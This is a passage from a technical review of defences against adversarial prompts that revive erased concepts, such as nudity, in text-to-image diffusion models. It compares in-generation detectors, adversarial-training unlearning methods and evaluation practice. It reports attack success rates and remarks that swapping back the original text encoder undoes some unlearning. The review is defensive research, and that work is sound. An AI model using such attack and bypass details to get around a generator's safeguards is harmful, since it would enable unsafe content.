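| IGD | 90.96% | 93.94% | 92.45% | 0.968 | 16.78% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 57.50% | 66.07% | 61.78% | 0.910 | 39.61% |
| Latent Guard | 57.26% | 61.29% | 59.28% | 0.687 | 82.39% |
| GuardT2I | 51.70% | 65.20% | 58.45% | 0.920 | 35.97% |

The accuracy figures make IGD's lead look larger than it is. OpenAI's service and GuardT2I both have an AUROC above 0.9, so they usually give unsafe prompts higher scores than captions. Their accuracy is low mainly because their thresholds don't suit these prompts. Latent Guard's AUROC is much lower, so a better threshold would help it less.

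IGD's results show how much the threshold matters. A version with three layers instead of five had an accuracy of 50.15%, no better than chance. Yet its AUROC was 0.965, slightly above the five-layer version's 0.955 on the same plain prompts, and its false positive rate at 95% detection was lower (16% versus 26%). With a suitable threshold, the three-layer version would have been at least as good as the five-layer one.

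The false positive rate at 95% detection is a fairer comparison because each detector has its own threshold. IGD still does best on average, but not on Prompting4Debugging, the only noise-prediction attack in the test. On that attack, GuardT2I wrongly rejected 4.5% of captions and IGD 7.5%, a difference of six captions out of 200.

IGD's higher accuracy on adversarial prompts than on plain ones also means little. Both tests included unmodified sexual prompts from I2P, and IGD's accuracy on these was 89.50% in the plain test and 94.25% in the adversarial one. This difference between two samples of the same kind of prompt is larger than the difference between the plain and adversarial averages.

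### Does the classifier detect content or the source of the prompt?

In both training and testing, the unsafe prompts came mainly from an online gallery of generated art, and the safe ones from COCO captions of everyday photographs. Predicted noise reflects a picture's style as well as its subject, so the network could do well partly by telling gallery art from ordinary photographs. Testing it on more COCO captions would not reveal this. SafeGuider's captions raised the same problem, but here the pictures may differ as well as the prompts.

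The way Yang, Huang and colleagues labelled the data makes this more likely. They counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, whatever picture it produced. Liu, Zhang and Long checked the pictures that SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, made from I2P prompts and found that only 32.28% were unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues had found a similar 39% with an earlier version. IGD flagged about 90% of the I2P prompts in its plain test, so many of the runs it stopped would probably have produced harmless pictures. It must be responding at least partly to something other than forbidden content, such as the prompt's theme or the picture's style.

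Another test suggests that style doesn't fully explain IGD's accuracy. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested IGD on 500 toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan whose sentence structure resembled COCO captions, and its accuracy was still 89.70%. But these prompts were explicit enough for text-only filters to detect without running the denoiser. OpenAI's service reached 95.00%, and a toxicity classifier called Detoxify reached 99.70%. The test also doesn't show how IGD treats harmless requests for gallery-style art, which could be measured using benign prompts from the same gallery as I2P.

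IGD's accuracy also doesn't rise steadily as the image forms. Measured separately at each step, it was 90.96% at step 5, 80.76% at step 15 and 90.26% at step 50. If the classifier depended only on how much of the image had formed, it should have been more accurate at the later steps. The early predictions may contain other cues that separate the two sets of prompts.

### Labelling the picture instead of the prompt

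Liu, Zhang and Long avoided the labelling problem with their own detector, Wukong. They used SDXL to make ten pictures for each of 7,640 prompts, with a different random seed each time. They then labelled each picture separately, with help from GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's moderation model, so the same prompt could supply both safe and unsafe examples.

Wukong examines the denoiser at step 10, just before its last cross-attention layer. It represents each of seven unsafe categories with one word, such as "sexual", and multiplies that word's embedding by the denoiser's own key matrix. It then compares the result with features of the unfinished image, much as the denoiser compares words with image regions. A small network turns these comparisons into a probability for each category.

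Wukong's AUROC was 0.955 on its own test prompts and 0.877 on I2P. The I2P figure is lower than IGD's, but Wukong had the harder task of predicting which I2P pictures would be unsafe. On three attacks, its AUROC ranged from 0.834 for MMA-Diffusion to 0.918 for Ring-A-Bell. OpenAI's text service, the best of the text-based filters, scored between 0.579 and 0.651 on the same attacks. A text filter gives a prompt the same score every time, so it cannot predict which random seeds will produce an unsafe picture.

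*Detect-and-Guide* (2025) also uses cross-attention, but to locate harmful content within the image. It optimises special tokens for the harmful concept and maps where the partly generated image responds to them. A map from a single generation step can be enough for detection.

### Do these detectors work on newer models?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, retested IGD and Wukong on five generators and compared them with a detector of their own, CSTI. CSTI makes use of classifier-free guidance, which already runs the denoiser with and without the prompt. At a chosen layer, CSTI subtracts the activity without the prompt from the activity with it:

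D_t = H_t(prompt) − H_t(no prompt)

Early in the run, the picture is mostly noise, and much of the denoiser's activity is the same with or without the prompt. Subtracting one set of activity from the other removes the shared part and leaves the prompt's effect. CSTI records the mean and typical size of these differences at steps 5, 10 and 15, and a linear classifier turns them into one score. Training the classifier for each generator takes 144 plain examples of the forbidden concept and 256 benign examples, with no adversarial prompts.

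CSTI sets its threshold with another 200 benign prompts. It stops a run if at most 14 of them score as high as that run or higher. This rule guarantees an average false positive rate of at most 7.5%, but only if future benign prompts resemble those 200. The measured average was 4.2%.

For the comparison, Li, Wu and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 5% of 300 benign prompts. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts detected, weighting nudity and violence equally. Z-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are newer generators that use transformers rather than a U-Net.

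| Generator | Latent Guard | GuardT2I | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.27% | 39.99% | 90.80% | 84.18% | 94.86% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40.31% | 39.87% | 87.05% | 86.88% | 94.76% |
| SDXL | 42.00% | 40.71% | 83.81% | 80.03% | 94.75% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 42.82% | 41.76% | 75.92% | 77.56% | 92.39% |
| Z-Image | 41.19% | 40.34% | 79.76% | 76.19% | 95.75% |

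IGD's results held up well on the older models, even though the testers were presenting a rival method, but it did less well on the newer ones. Its detection rate for MMA-Diffusion prompts fell from 93.79% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 59.32% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 36.85% on Z-Image. The detection part of *Detect-and-Guide* did worse than IGD on every generator, averaging between 43% and 60%.

GuardT2I's results on Prompting4Debugging differ so much between two papers that neither result is conclusive alone. In the IGD paper, GuardT2I caught 95% of these prompts with a false positive rate of 4.5%. In Li, Wu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it caught only 48% with a false positive rate of 5%. Both tests adjusted the detection threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the gap. A difference in the benign prompts, the sample of attack prompts or the detector's setup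 must have had a large effect.

The retest also included a collection labelled "UnLearn source", taken from the UnlearnDiffAtk paper. CSTI caught between 95.07% and 100% of it. The collection probably contains the 142 nudity prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk started from, not the versions with optimised tokens, because CSTI's rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 142. IGD's 96.97% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not, so either the detectors were not tested on exactly the same prompts, or the testers averaged several runs.

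Li, Wu and colleagues also adapted the trainable detectors with 200 examples of benign prompts that closely resemble unsafe requests, then tested all the detectors on 1,600 such prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSTI wrongly rejected 5.27% of these prompts, IGD 15.78%, Wukong 20.38% and GuardT2I 32.50%. On version 3.5, CSTI's rate rose to 8.25%. The test doesn't measure how many unsafe prompts each detector would catch at the same threshold.

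### Unlearned models are a different case

IGD, Wukong and CSTI were all tested on generators that had not unlearned anything. The IGD paper includes ESD only as a competing defence and does not use IGD to monitor it. Some of the attack prompts were made to break unlearned models, but these tests ran them on ordinary ones.

The difference matters most for training, because IGD and CSTI learn from plain requests for the forbidden content. Many of those requests no longer produce that content on an ESD model, because ESD has changed the noise predictions for such prompts. An operator who repeated the published training on an ESD model would still label those runs unsafe, so the classifier would partly learn to recognise whatever the model now draws in place of nudity. It could then miss an adversarial prompt that brings the nudity back.

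Training the classifier on the original model and then using it to monitor the unlearned one would avoid the wrong labels. But the classifier would receive predictions from a denoiser it wasn't trained on, and nobody knows in advance how much accuracy it would lose. The operator could instead label finished pictures, as Liu, Zhang and Long did. This would require enough pictures in which unlearning had failed, and if most came from known attacks, the detector might not recognise new ones.

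UCE could cause a further problem for Wukong because it rewrites the key matrices that Wukong reuses. After UCE redirects the concept's name to a substitute, the query that Wukong makes from a related word may no longer match the parts of the picture that show the concept. These difficulties follow from how the methods work, but experiments might show that they are small or easy to fix.

Testing a prompt once doesn't establish that it will remain safe, which is another good reason to monitor each run of an unlearned model. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) examines prompts that seem safe in a first test but bring the erased concept back from another ordinary random start, without anyone optimising the prompt or the noise.

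Erased styles and objects have received less attention. Yang, Huang and colleagues used 50 prompts each for bicycles, boats and trains, and found that the predicted noise formed a separate group for each object. This suggests that a similar detector could recognise an erased object, but they didn't build one. A painter's style may be harder to recognise, because an early step can settle the layout while the brushwork is still undecided.

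### Checking the finished picture

A classifier of the finished image avoids most of these difficulties. It needs neither the prompt nor the denoiser's internal activity, so rewording the prompt can't hide what the picture shows. It works whether or not the generator has unlearned the concept, as long as it can recognise the concept in the generator's pictures. To evade it, an attacker would have to find a prompt that produces the forbidden content in a form the classifier misses, such as an unfamiliar style.

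Such classifiers don't work well on half-finished pictures. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the image classifier Falconsai on rough reconstructions from step 20 of 50. It flagged every picture, so its accuracy was about 50% on most generators. Their own detector, also called FlowGuard, converts the compressed picture into a small image with a linear formula, filters out fine detail, and uses a classifier trained on increasingly noisy pictures.

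At step 20, FlowGuard's accuracy was 86% to 91% on the five generators in its training data and 74% to 89% on four others. At the last steps, it reached about 94%. These figures suggest how much accuracy an operator loses by deciding early. People labelled the test pictures, so the figures don't depend on another classifier's judgement. The results on the four other generators give some reason to hope that FlowGuard would work on unlearned models, but Yang, Fan and colleagues did not test any.

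The 94% figure is a recent indication of how well a classifier can judge a nearly finished picture. A classifier might do better with clearer images, because FlowGuard uses small, blurred reconstructions. Even so, 94% would be too low for a public service that relied on this check alone. If the classifier made errors at the same rate on safe and unsafe pictures, the service would withhold about 6% of permitted pictures, or 60,000 out of a million.

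Some errors come from disagreement about what counts as unsafe. GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's moderation model labelled the pictures for Wukong. Liu, Zhang and Long checked about 10% of the pictures by hand, mostly because the two models' labels differed, which implies that they differed on more than 5% of the pictures. In one example, the same suggestive prompt produced pictures of hands with two different seeds, and only one picture was labelled "sexual". A stricter threshold would catch more such pictures, but it would also block more harmless art.

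Liu, Zhang and Long describe Wukong as about as accurate as image filters, but they did not compare it with one. Their labels came from models applied to the finished picture, so an image filter using the same models would have had an unfair advantage. Using the same model for filtering and judging can also distort attack success rates. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, a test suite for attacks on image generators, an attack counts as successful only if its picture passes the image checker and a separate judge then finds it harmful. If the same classifier were used for both steps, no attack could count as successful, however many harmful pictures the classifier missed.

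*JailbreakDiffBench* therefore also reports a rate that requires human confirmation, with five people judging each picture. This excludes pictures that the automatic judge wrongly labeled harmful but does not add harmful ones it missed, so the rate can still be too low.

A combination of early checks may work nearly as well as a separate safety filter. *InGuard* (2026) describes a system that grades the prompt's embedding, changes the embeddings of risky prompts, and checks an estimate of the finished picture during denoising. On five open-weight generators, it kept 97.9% to 98.8% of results safe. This was at least as good as the external filter it was compared with, and it disturbed 57.5% to 73.5% fewer benign requests. The safety rate includes the effect of changing embeddings, so it is not a detection rate.

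### What the checks cost

Liu, Zhang and Long estimate that generating a full image with SDXL and then classifying it takes more than 10 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for Wukong. Li, Wu and colleagues measured complete runs that took from 2.4 seconds with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62 seconds with Z-Image. Stopping at step 15 saved 61% to 72% of that time.

Early detection saves computation only on rejected requests. If a service stops one run in 10,000, early detection reduces its total computation by less than 0.01%, and the check adds a little work to every run (about 0.12 seconds for Wukong's classifier). Early stopping matters more when a large share of requests is unsafe, or when an attacker submits many prompts to see which ones work. Otherwise, the operator could let the run finish and use the more accurate check.

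Like Stable Diffusion's bundled safety checker, all of these checks are separate from the generator's weights, so someone who downloads an unlearned model can leave them out. A hosted service can still benefit from them, even if its model's weights are public. An attacker can search for prompts on a private copy without the checks, but to get an image from the service, they have to submit the prompt to it, and the operator can run the checks there.

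## Can the model be made to resist prompts that detectors miss?

If a prompt gets past every detector, only the unlearning itself can stop it. Early unlearning methods trained the model on little more than the concept's name, so many other prompts could still produce the concept. To block more of these prompts, developers can use adversarial training, in which they attack the model during unlearning and use each successful attack as a training example. Researchers had already used this technique to make image classifiers resist subtly altered pictures.

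### Attack and repair in alternation

The training alternates between two steps. In the attack step, the developers hold the weights fixed and look for an input, close to the concept's name, that makes the current model generate the erased concept. In the repair step, they hold that input fixed and update the weights so that it no longer does this. They then attack the updated model, because other inputs may still work.

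Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write this as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ: L_unlearn(θ, c*), where c* is the input c′ near c that minimises L_attack(θ, c′)

Here θ stands for the weights being trained and c for the concept's name. L_attack is low when c′ revives the concept, and L_unlearn is low when the model no longer responds to c*. For L_unlearn, Zhang and colleagues use the loss from ESD with the adversarial input in place of the name. For L_attack, they use

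E‖ε_θ(x_t | c′) − ε_orig(x_t | c)‖²

which is small when the unlearned model's predictions under c′ match the original model's predictions under c. Prompting4Debugging has the same goal.

Repairing the model is slow because every repair requires a new search, and a search against an unlearned model can take many minutes for a single prompt.

### RACE erases a neighbourhood

Kim, Min and Yang, in *R.A.C.E*, a paper from the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision, made the search much cheaper. Their method, RACE, doesn't look for words. It adds a small change δ to the embedding of the concept's name and chooses δ to minimise

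‖ε − ε_θ(x_t | c + δ)‖²

for a picture of the concept. This is the noise-prediction error again, so RACE in effect trains the model against a noise-prediction attack. Other attacks work through many denoising steps. Kim and colleagues knew from the work on Diffusion Classifier that one step can be enough to classify a picture, and found that one step can also be enough to revive a concept that ESD had erased.

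In the repair step, RACE trains the denoiser to respond to c + δ as ESD trains it to respond to c. RACE therefore erases a small region around c in the embedding space, rather than only the single point that ESD erases.

The table compares the two under UnlearnDiffAtk. It also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of a model's pictures are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. FID depends on which photographs and how many pictures are used, so scores can be compared only within one study.

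| Erased concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 18.88 | 25.16 |
| Violence | 79% | 68% | 21.55 | 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 85% | 80% | 21.50 | 24.87 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 4% | 19.16 | 20.65 |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Parachute | 60% | 38% | 19.72 | 26.42 |

RACE lowered the attack's success rate for every concept, but the attack still worked on almost half of the nudity prompts, and the reduction was small for violence and illegal acts. Image quality fell in every row. It fell least for Van Gogh's style, perhaps because ESD removes styles by changing only the cross-attention layers.

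Kim and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost image quality by penalising changes to the weights. For nudity, this improved the FID from 25.16 to 24.42 but raised the attack's success rate from 47% to 62%. The penalty recovered about an eighth of the lost quality but lost almost half of the gain in robustness. They also tried erasing three related words along with "nudity". The success rate fell only from 47% to 46%, and the FID worsened to 30.97. Against Prompting4Debugging, erasing the extra words lowered the success rate more, from 49% to 42%.

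### AdvUnlearn moves the training to the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they developed AdvUnlearn. Their results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show how they arrived at the final version. They generated the adversarial prompts for all these tests with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Method | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.70 |
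| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Simply adding adversarial training to ESD lowered the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points but badly degraded ordinary images. ESD's loss has no term to protect other content, and the attack step makes training change the weights more.

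Zhang and colleagues therefore added ordinary prompts to the repair step. They took object names from two standard image collections, put them into the template "a photo of" followed by the name, and had a language model remove those related to the erased concept. This left 243 prompts. In each round, they draw five at random and add a penalty to the loss:

γ · E‖ε_θ(x_t | c̃) − ε_orig(x_t | c̃)‖²

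Here c̃ is an ordinary prompt, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows as the new model's predictions for ordinary prompts diverge from the original model's. The prompts aren't meant to teach the model particular objects, and the protection seems to extend to objects not among the 243.

The penalty brought the FID back to 19.88, but the success rate rose to 64.79%, not far below the rate for plain ESD. Training the text encoder instead of the denoiser, with the same penalty, lowered the success rate to 21.13% and slightly improved the FID. At that rate, 30 of 142 prompts succeeded against AdvUnlearn, compared with 104 against ESD.

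Zhang and colleagues chose the text encoder partly because it has fewer parameters than the denoiser, so training converges faster. Earlier research had also found that the components that determine what appears in a picture are concentrated there. Another likely reason is that a denoiser would have to resist effective embeddings throughout the embedding space, while a text encoder only has to stop turning typed prompts into them.

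A low attack success rate means little without a measure of image quality, because damaging the model is an easy way to lower it. In the fifth row of the table, ESD was applied to the text encoder without ordinary prompts to protect quality. It resisted the attack far better than AdvUnlearn, but its FID of 59.10 means that the encoder had lost much of its ability to encode prompts of any kind.

AdvUnlearn did even better on styles and objects. For Van Gogh's style, attacks succeeded 36% of the time against ESD and 2% against AdvUnlearn. For churches, the rates were 60% and 6%. AdvUnlearn also had a lower FID than ESD for both. Retraining the encoder's first layer was enough for these concepts, while nudity required retraining many layers.

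Researchers use the CLIP score to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, which FID doesn't measure. The score compares the embeddings of the picture and the text, and higher is better. Unlearning nudity with AdvUnlearn made the encoder somewhat worse at conveying what users asked for, lowering the score from 0.311 to 0.290. ESD lowered it to 0.302.

The retrained encoder also works in other models that use the same type of encoder. Zhang and colleagues put it into Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training, and the attack success rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. In two customised models, the rate fell less, from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper and from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen. An operator who runs many variants could therefore protect them all with one encoder, but some would be protected better than others.

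### S-GRACE aims the attack at related words

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that the attack step in earlier methods searches the wrong parts of the encoder's space. They wrote 200 prompts for each concept and measured how far each method's adversarial examples lay from the centre of those prompts in that space. For nudity, the distance was 188 for RACE and 108 for AdvUnlearn.

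S-GRACE begins each search from words that a language model considers closely related to the concept, whereas earlier methods began near the concept's name. The attack then minimises the sum of the noise-prediction error and the distance between the encoder's output for the adversarial example and the original encoder's output for the concept. The distance term keeps the search close to the concept. The distance for nudity fell to 23, but some of that drop is expected because the method minimises a closely related distance.

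In the repair step, S-GRACE also trains only the text encoder. Its loss has three parts, which

- push the adversarial example's embedding away from the concept,
- keep it from moving too far from where it was, and
- hold the embeddings of unrelated words in place.

None of these requires the denoiser, which helps to explain why training is fast. Yin and colleagues report that S-GRACE trains in four minutes, against 1,170 for AdvUnlearn and 72 for RACE. The claimed 90% reduction matches the comparison with STEREO, which takes 40 minutes. The reduction is above 99% compared with AdvUnlearn. RECE takes under a minute, but it resists attacks much less well than S-GRACE.

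UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 18 of 142 nudity prompts (12.68%). Yin and colleagues claim that S-GRACE improves erasure by at least 26%, but they don't explain how they calculated this. Averaged over plain prompts and three attacks, the rate for nudity fell from 16.38% with AdvUnlearn to 8.80% with S-GRACE, a relative reduction of 46%. For illegal acts, the average over plain prompts and two attacks fell from 61.67% with RACE to 50.68% with S-GRACE, a reduction of 18%. If the 26% refers to relative reductions in these averages, the claim does not hold for illegal acts. The paper's summary figures also need some care, because it gives RACE's average for nudity as both 30.18% and 22.16%.

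Broad categories remain the hardest to defend. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 37.62% of violence prompts and 73.47% of illegal-act prompts. Against AdvUnlearn, it succeeded on 68.32% and 78.57%, respectively. "Illegal acts" covers many different kinds of scenes, and a few dozen adversarial examples can hardly represent them all.

Yin and colleagues' explanation is that examples closer to the concept make erasure more robust. This fits their results for nudity better than those for violence or Van Gogh's style. For violence, the examples from a method called CPE were closer to the concept than RACE's (154 against 190), yet the attack succeeded more often against CPE (91% against 68%). For Van Gogh's style, the attack had a 0% success rate against Receler, the method with the most distant examples. S-GRACE's ablations support the explanation better, because the attack's success rate for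 nudity rose to 73.94% when Yin and colleagues removed the guidance from S-GRACE's attack step.

### AEGIS changes the target of the repair

Li and colleagues returned to the denoiser. They argue that ESD misses words such as "erotic" because it pushes predictions away from the direction of only one word, and that word may lie at the edge of the concept.

AEGIS keeps the adversarial input from AdvUnlearn and adds a second optimised embedding, the adversarial erasure target. In each round, AEGIS adjusts this embedding so that the original model's predictions under it are close to both the original model's and the partly unlearned model's current predictions for the concept's name. The resulting embedding is meant to represent the centre of the concept. The repair step then uses ESD's formula with this embedding in place of the concept's name, to push the model away from the whole group of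 related terms.

To protect other content, AEGIS uses no ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues argue that a small set can't stand for everything the original model learned, and could even teach back traces of the erased concept. They limit how far the weights move. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure loss, and let g_r be the difference between the current weights and the original ones. When the two point in conflicting directions, the method updates the weights with

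g = g_e − ω · (⟨g_e, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

The conflict means that the next erasure step would move the weights further from the original model. The correction cancels exactly that part of the movement when ω = 1 and none of it when ω = 0. AEGIS starts with ω = 0 so that erasure can begin, then adjusts ω during training. When there is no conflict, AEGIS does not change the erasure step.

For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 8.45% of prompts, and the FID was 17.43, closer to the original model's 16.70 than ESD's or AdvUnlearn's. Without the new target, the attack succeeded on 52.11% of prompts, so the target provides most of the robustness. Holding ω at 1 throughout improved the FID slightly, to 17.31, but raised the attack's success rate to 14.08%.

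The AEGIS paper makes its lead over AdvUnlearn look larger than it is. Li and colleagues compared only methods that train the denoiser, so for nudity they listed the 64.79% attack success rate of AdvUnlearn's weaker, denoiser version. The recommended version, which trains the text encoder, has a rate of 21.13%. But the FID and CLIP score in the same entry, 19.34 and 0.290, match those Zhang and colleagues report for the text-encoder version, so the entry seems to combine the worse robustness of one version with the image quality of the other.

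The next table uses the recommended version of each method. The figures for AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and AEGIS come from their developers' own tests with UnlearnDiffAtk, and the ESD figures come from the papers on AdvUnlearn and AEGIS.

| Erased concept | ESD | AdvUnlearn | S-GRACE | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 12.68% | 8.45% |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
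| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 0% | 16% |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| Tench | 48% | 4% | 2% | 6% |

All three methods are far more robust than ESD. AEGIS has a clear advantage over AdvUnlearn only for nudity, and it does worse on Van Gogh's style. The style and object tests use about 50 prompts each, and Yin and colleagues generated their own prompts, so gaps of a few points between the last three columns may be due to chance.

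AEGIS was tuned on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it was much less effective when Li and colleagues tested it on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data. The attack success rate rose to 26.76% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style and 16% for churches. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because concepts are more entangled in version 2.1.

### Moving unsafe embeddings without an attack step

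A defence can also change what the denoiser receives without first judging whether the prompt is an attack. In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Ahn and Jung retrain the text encoder to give unsafe prompts harmless embeddings. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), handles every prompt in the same way and has no detection threshold, whereas SafeGuider's steering shortens a prompt only after a classifier has flagged it.

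They trained it on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the dataset behind Latent Guard. For each unsafe prompt, they find the safe prompt whose embedding s is least similar to it and compute a target:

t = s − λ · n / ‖n‖

The vector n is the embedding of "nudity", and λ sets how much of that direction to remove. The subtraction is necessary because even the selected safe embeddings point slightly towards "nudity". Training moves the unsafe embeddings to their targets and keeps the safe ones where they were. It also moves the embedding of "nudity" to that of the empty prompt, so that an attacker who extracts the concept from the encoder gets something with no meaning.

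DES uses no adversarial prompts in training. Ahn and Jung expected it to work on them anyway because their embeddings pointed towards "nudity", as those of plain unsafe prompts do. After training, the embeddings of both kinds pointed away from it. DES takes 90 seconds to train and doesn't slow generation. The developer needs the encoder's weights but not the denoiser's.

Ahn and Jung compared it with other defences on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One of these, SAFREE, works at generation time and needs no training. It masks parts of the prompt's embedding, measures their distance from unsafe concepts and filters accordingly, which adds computation to each request. The second column of the table shows the number of exposed body parts in pictures from I2P prompts.

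| Defence | Body parts, I2P | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 851 | 95.78% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| SAFREE | 263 | Not reported | 27.09 | 25.82 |
| ESD | 105 | 60.56% | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27 | 19.72% | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| DES | 16 | 18.31% | 15.44 | 25.52 |

DES and AdvUnlearn perform almost equally against UnlearnDiffAtk. If the test used the usual 142 prompts, they differ by two prompts. DES's advantages are speed and image quality. The comparison suggests that much of AdvUnlearn's benefit may come from retraining the encoder at all, rather than from the attack step, but this is hard to settle from one study by the developers of one of the methods.

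Prompts from four attacks made without access to the defended model succeeded 0.52% of the time on average against DES and 1.44% against AdvUnlearn. DES also works on FLUX.1, a newer generator with several text encoders, which Ahn and Jung retrained separately. The average attack success rate there fell from 56.38% to 8.86%, although the paper's abstract gives 9.47%.

For benign users, DES worsens images mainly when the request borders on nudity. It is designed to preserve a safe prompt's embedding less strictly the more the prompt resembles "nudity", so images of a life-drawing class or an anatomical plate may change more than images of a lighthouse. The CLIP score fell by about 0.9 points on everyday captions, but few of those border on nudity, and Ahn and Jung report no separate figure for prompts that do.

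### What robustness costs

Developers do the training only once, but the time it takes varies widely by method. On the same type of graphics processor, Li and colleagues measured about one hour for ESD, two for AEGIS and 31 for AdvUnlearn. Yin and colleagues report 19.5 hours for AdvUnlearn, and Zhang and colleagues' time per round implies about 22. A faster version of AdvUnlearn, which takes a single step in each search for an adversarial prompt, cuts the time per round from 79 seconds to 12 but has an attack success rate for nudity of 28.87% instead of 21.13%. Even 31 hours on one processor is a small expense for a company, but the expense matters more if the operator has to erase hundreds of artists' styles or repeat the training for every new model.

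Damage to permitted content is the larger drawback, and the usual measures, FID and CLIP score, capture only part of it because they average over thousands of everyday captions, most of which are unrelated to the erased concept. DES had a better FID than the undefended model but a worse CLIP score. It probably did not improve the generator in any way users would notice, so small differences in FID are weak evidence of quality.

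Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether the model can still draw related things. They generated pictures of several object classes and checked them with an image classifier. After ESD erased parachutes, the classifier recognised the other classes 57% of the time, compared with 41% after RACE. For golf balls, the figures were 45% and 35%, and for churches 57% and 53%. They think RACE affects nearby concepts because it erases a whole region around the target. The same reasoning would apply to any method that erases a broader area, including S-GRACE and AEGIS, though the damage depends on how well the method protects nearby concepts.

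When Yin and colleagues removed either of the terms that protect other content, no attack prompt succeeded for nudity, but the FID rose from 15 to about 90, which means much worse images. ScissorHands matches AdvUnlearn's 6% attack success rate for churches, but its FID is 68.02 against AdvUnlearn's 18.06. An operator should therefore compare success rates only among models that still draw acceptable pictures, and should test permitted subjects close to the erased one, such as swimwear for nudity or castles for churches.

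Some unlearning methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small module that steers the model away from the concept. Li and colleagues point out that a malicious user who has the weights can simply remove such a module, and they cite the adapter SPM as an example.

A retrained text encoder has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues present the encoder as a part that anyone can plug into another model, but a user can just as easily put the original back. AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and DES all leave the denoiser unchanged, and the original CLIP encoder is publicly available, so swapping it in should undo the unlearning without any search for a prompt. RACE and AEGIS change the denoiser, so a user would have to replace the main part of the model. Users of a hosted service can't replace either part, so the provider can choose which one to retrain based on robustness and quality alone.

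### What still gets through

Adversarially trained models fail less often than their predecessors, but later tests still found prompts that defeat them. When Yin and colleagues attacked AdvUnlearn, Prompting4Debugging succeeded on 19.72% of nudity prompts and Ring-A-Bell on 16.90%.

AdvUnlearn's main results also come from tests against an attack similar to the one used in its training. Zhang and colleagues correctly call UnlearnDiffAtk an unseen attack, but its objective closely resembles that of AdvUnlearn's attack step. The same research group developed both AdvUnlearn and UnlearnDiffAtk.

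Zhang and colleagues also tested a less similar attack, which learns a new token embedding from pictures of the concept and inserts it into the prompt. It revived nudity in 39.44% of cases, almost twice the rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, and Van Gogh's style in 28%, compared with 2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. It revived parachutes in 48% of cases. Users who can only type prompts into a hosted service could not insert such an embedding.

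Ahn and Jung ran the same type of attack against AdvUnlearn for nudity and measured a success rate of only 6.15%. Their version was evidently much weaker, because it succeeded just 35.13% of the time on a model with no defence. The difference between 6% and 39% for the same defence shows how much a robustness figure depends on the strength of the attack.

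## How should a detector or a combination of defences be tested?

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, 1,000 of them adversarial, and its detector rejects 95% of the adversarial prompts and 5% of the benign ones. The detector stops 950 adversarial prompts but also rejects 49,950 benign ones, so fewer than 2% of the prompts it rejects are adversarial.

If π is the share of adversarial prompts, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

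π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

Lowering f to 0.1% cuts the number of wrongly rejected prompts to 999 and raises the share of correct alarms to about 49%. Raising d to 100% while leaving f at 5% would catch only 50 more attacks, and the share of correct alarms would stay below 2%. When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms helps a developer much more than catching a few more attacks.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does with the flagged prompt. A detector that flags one legitimate prompt in 20 would drive users away if the operator refused every flagged prompt, but it could still serve as a first stage that sends suspicious prompts to a slower check.

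Testers need many benign prompts to establish a very low false positive rate. If a detector rejects none of n benign prompts, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 1% for 300 prompts, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no false positives. Li, Wu and colleagues used 300 benign prompts to compare CSTI with its rivals, which is enough to set a threshold at a 5% false positive rate but not at 0.1%.

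### Conditions of a fair test

The test should use the unlearned model that the operator will deploy, with its own text encoder and sampling settings. The published tests of In-Generation Detection, for example, did not do this. The tester should label the pictures instead of assuming that every attack prompt succeeds, and should report how often the model fails without an attack.

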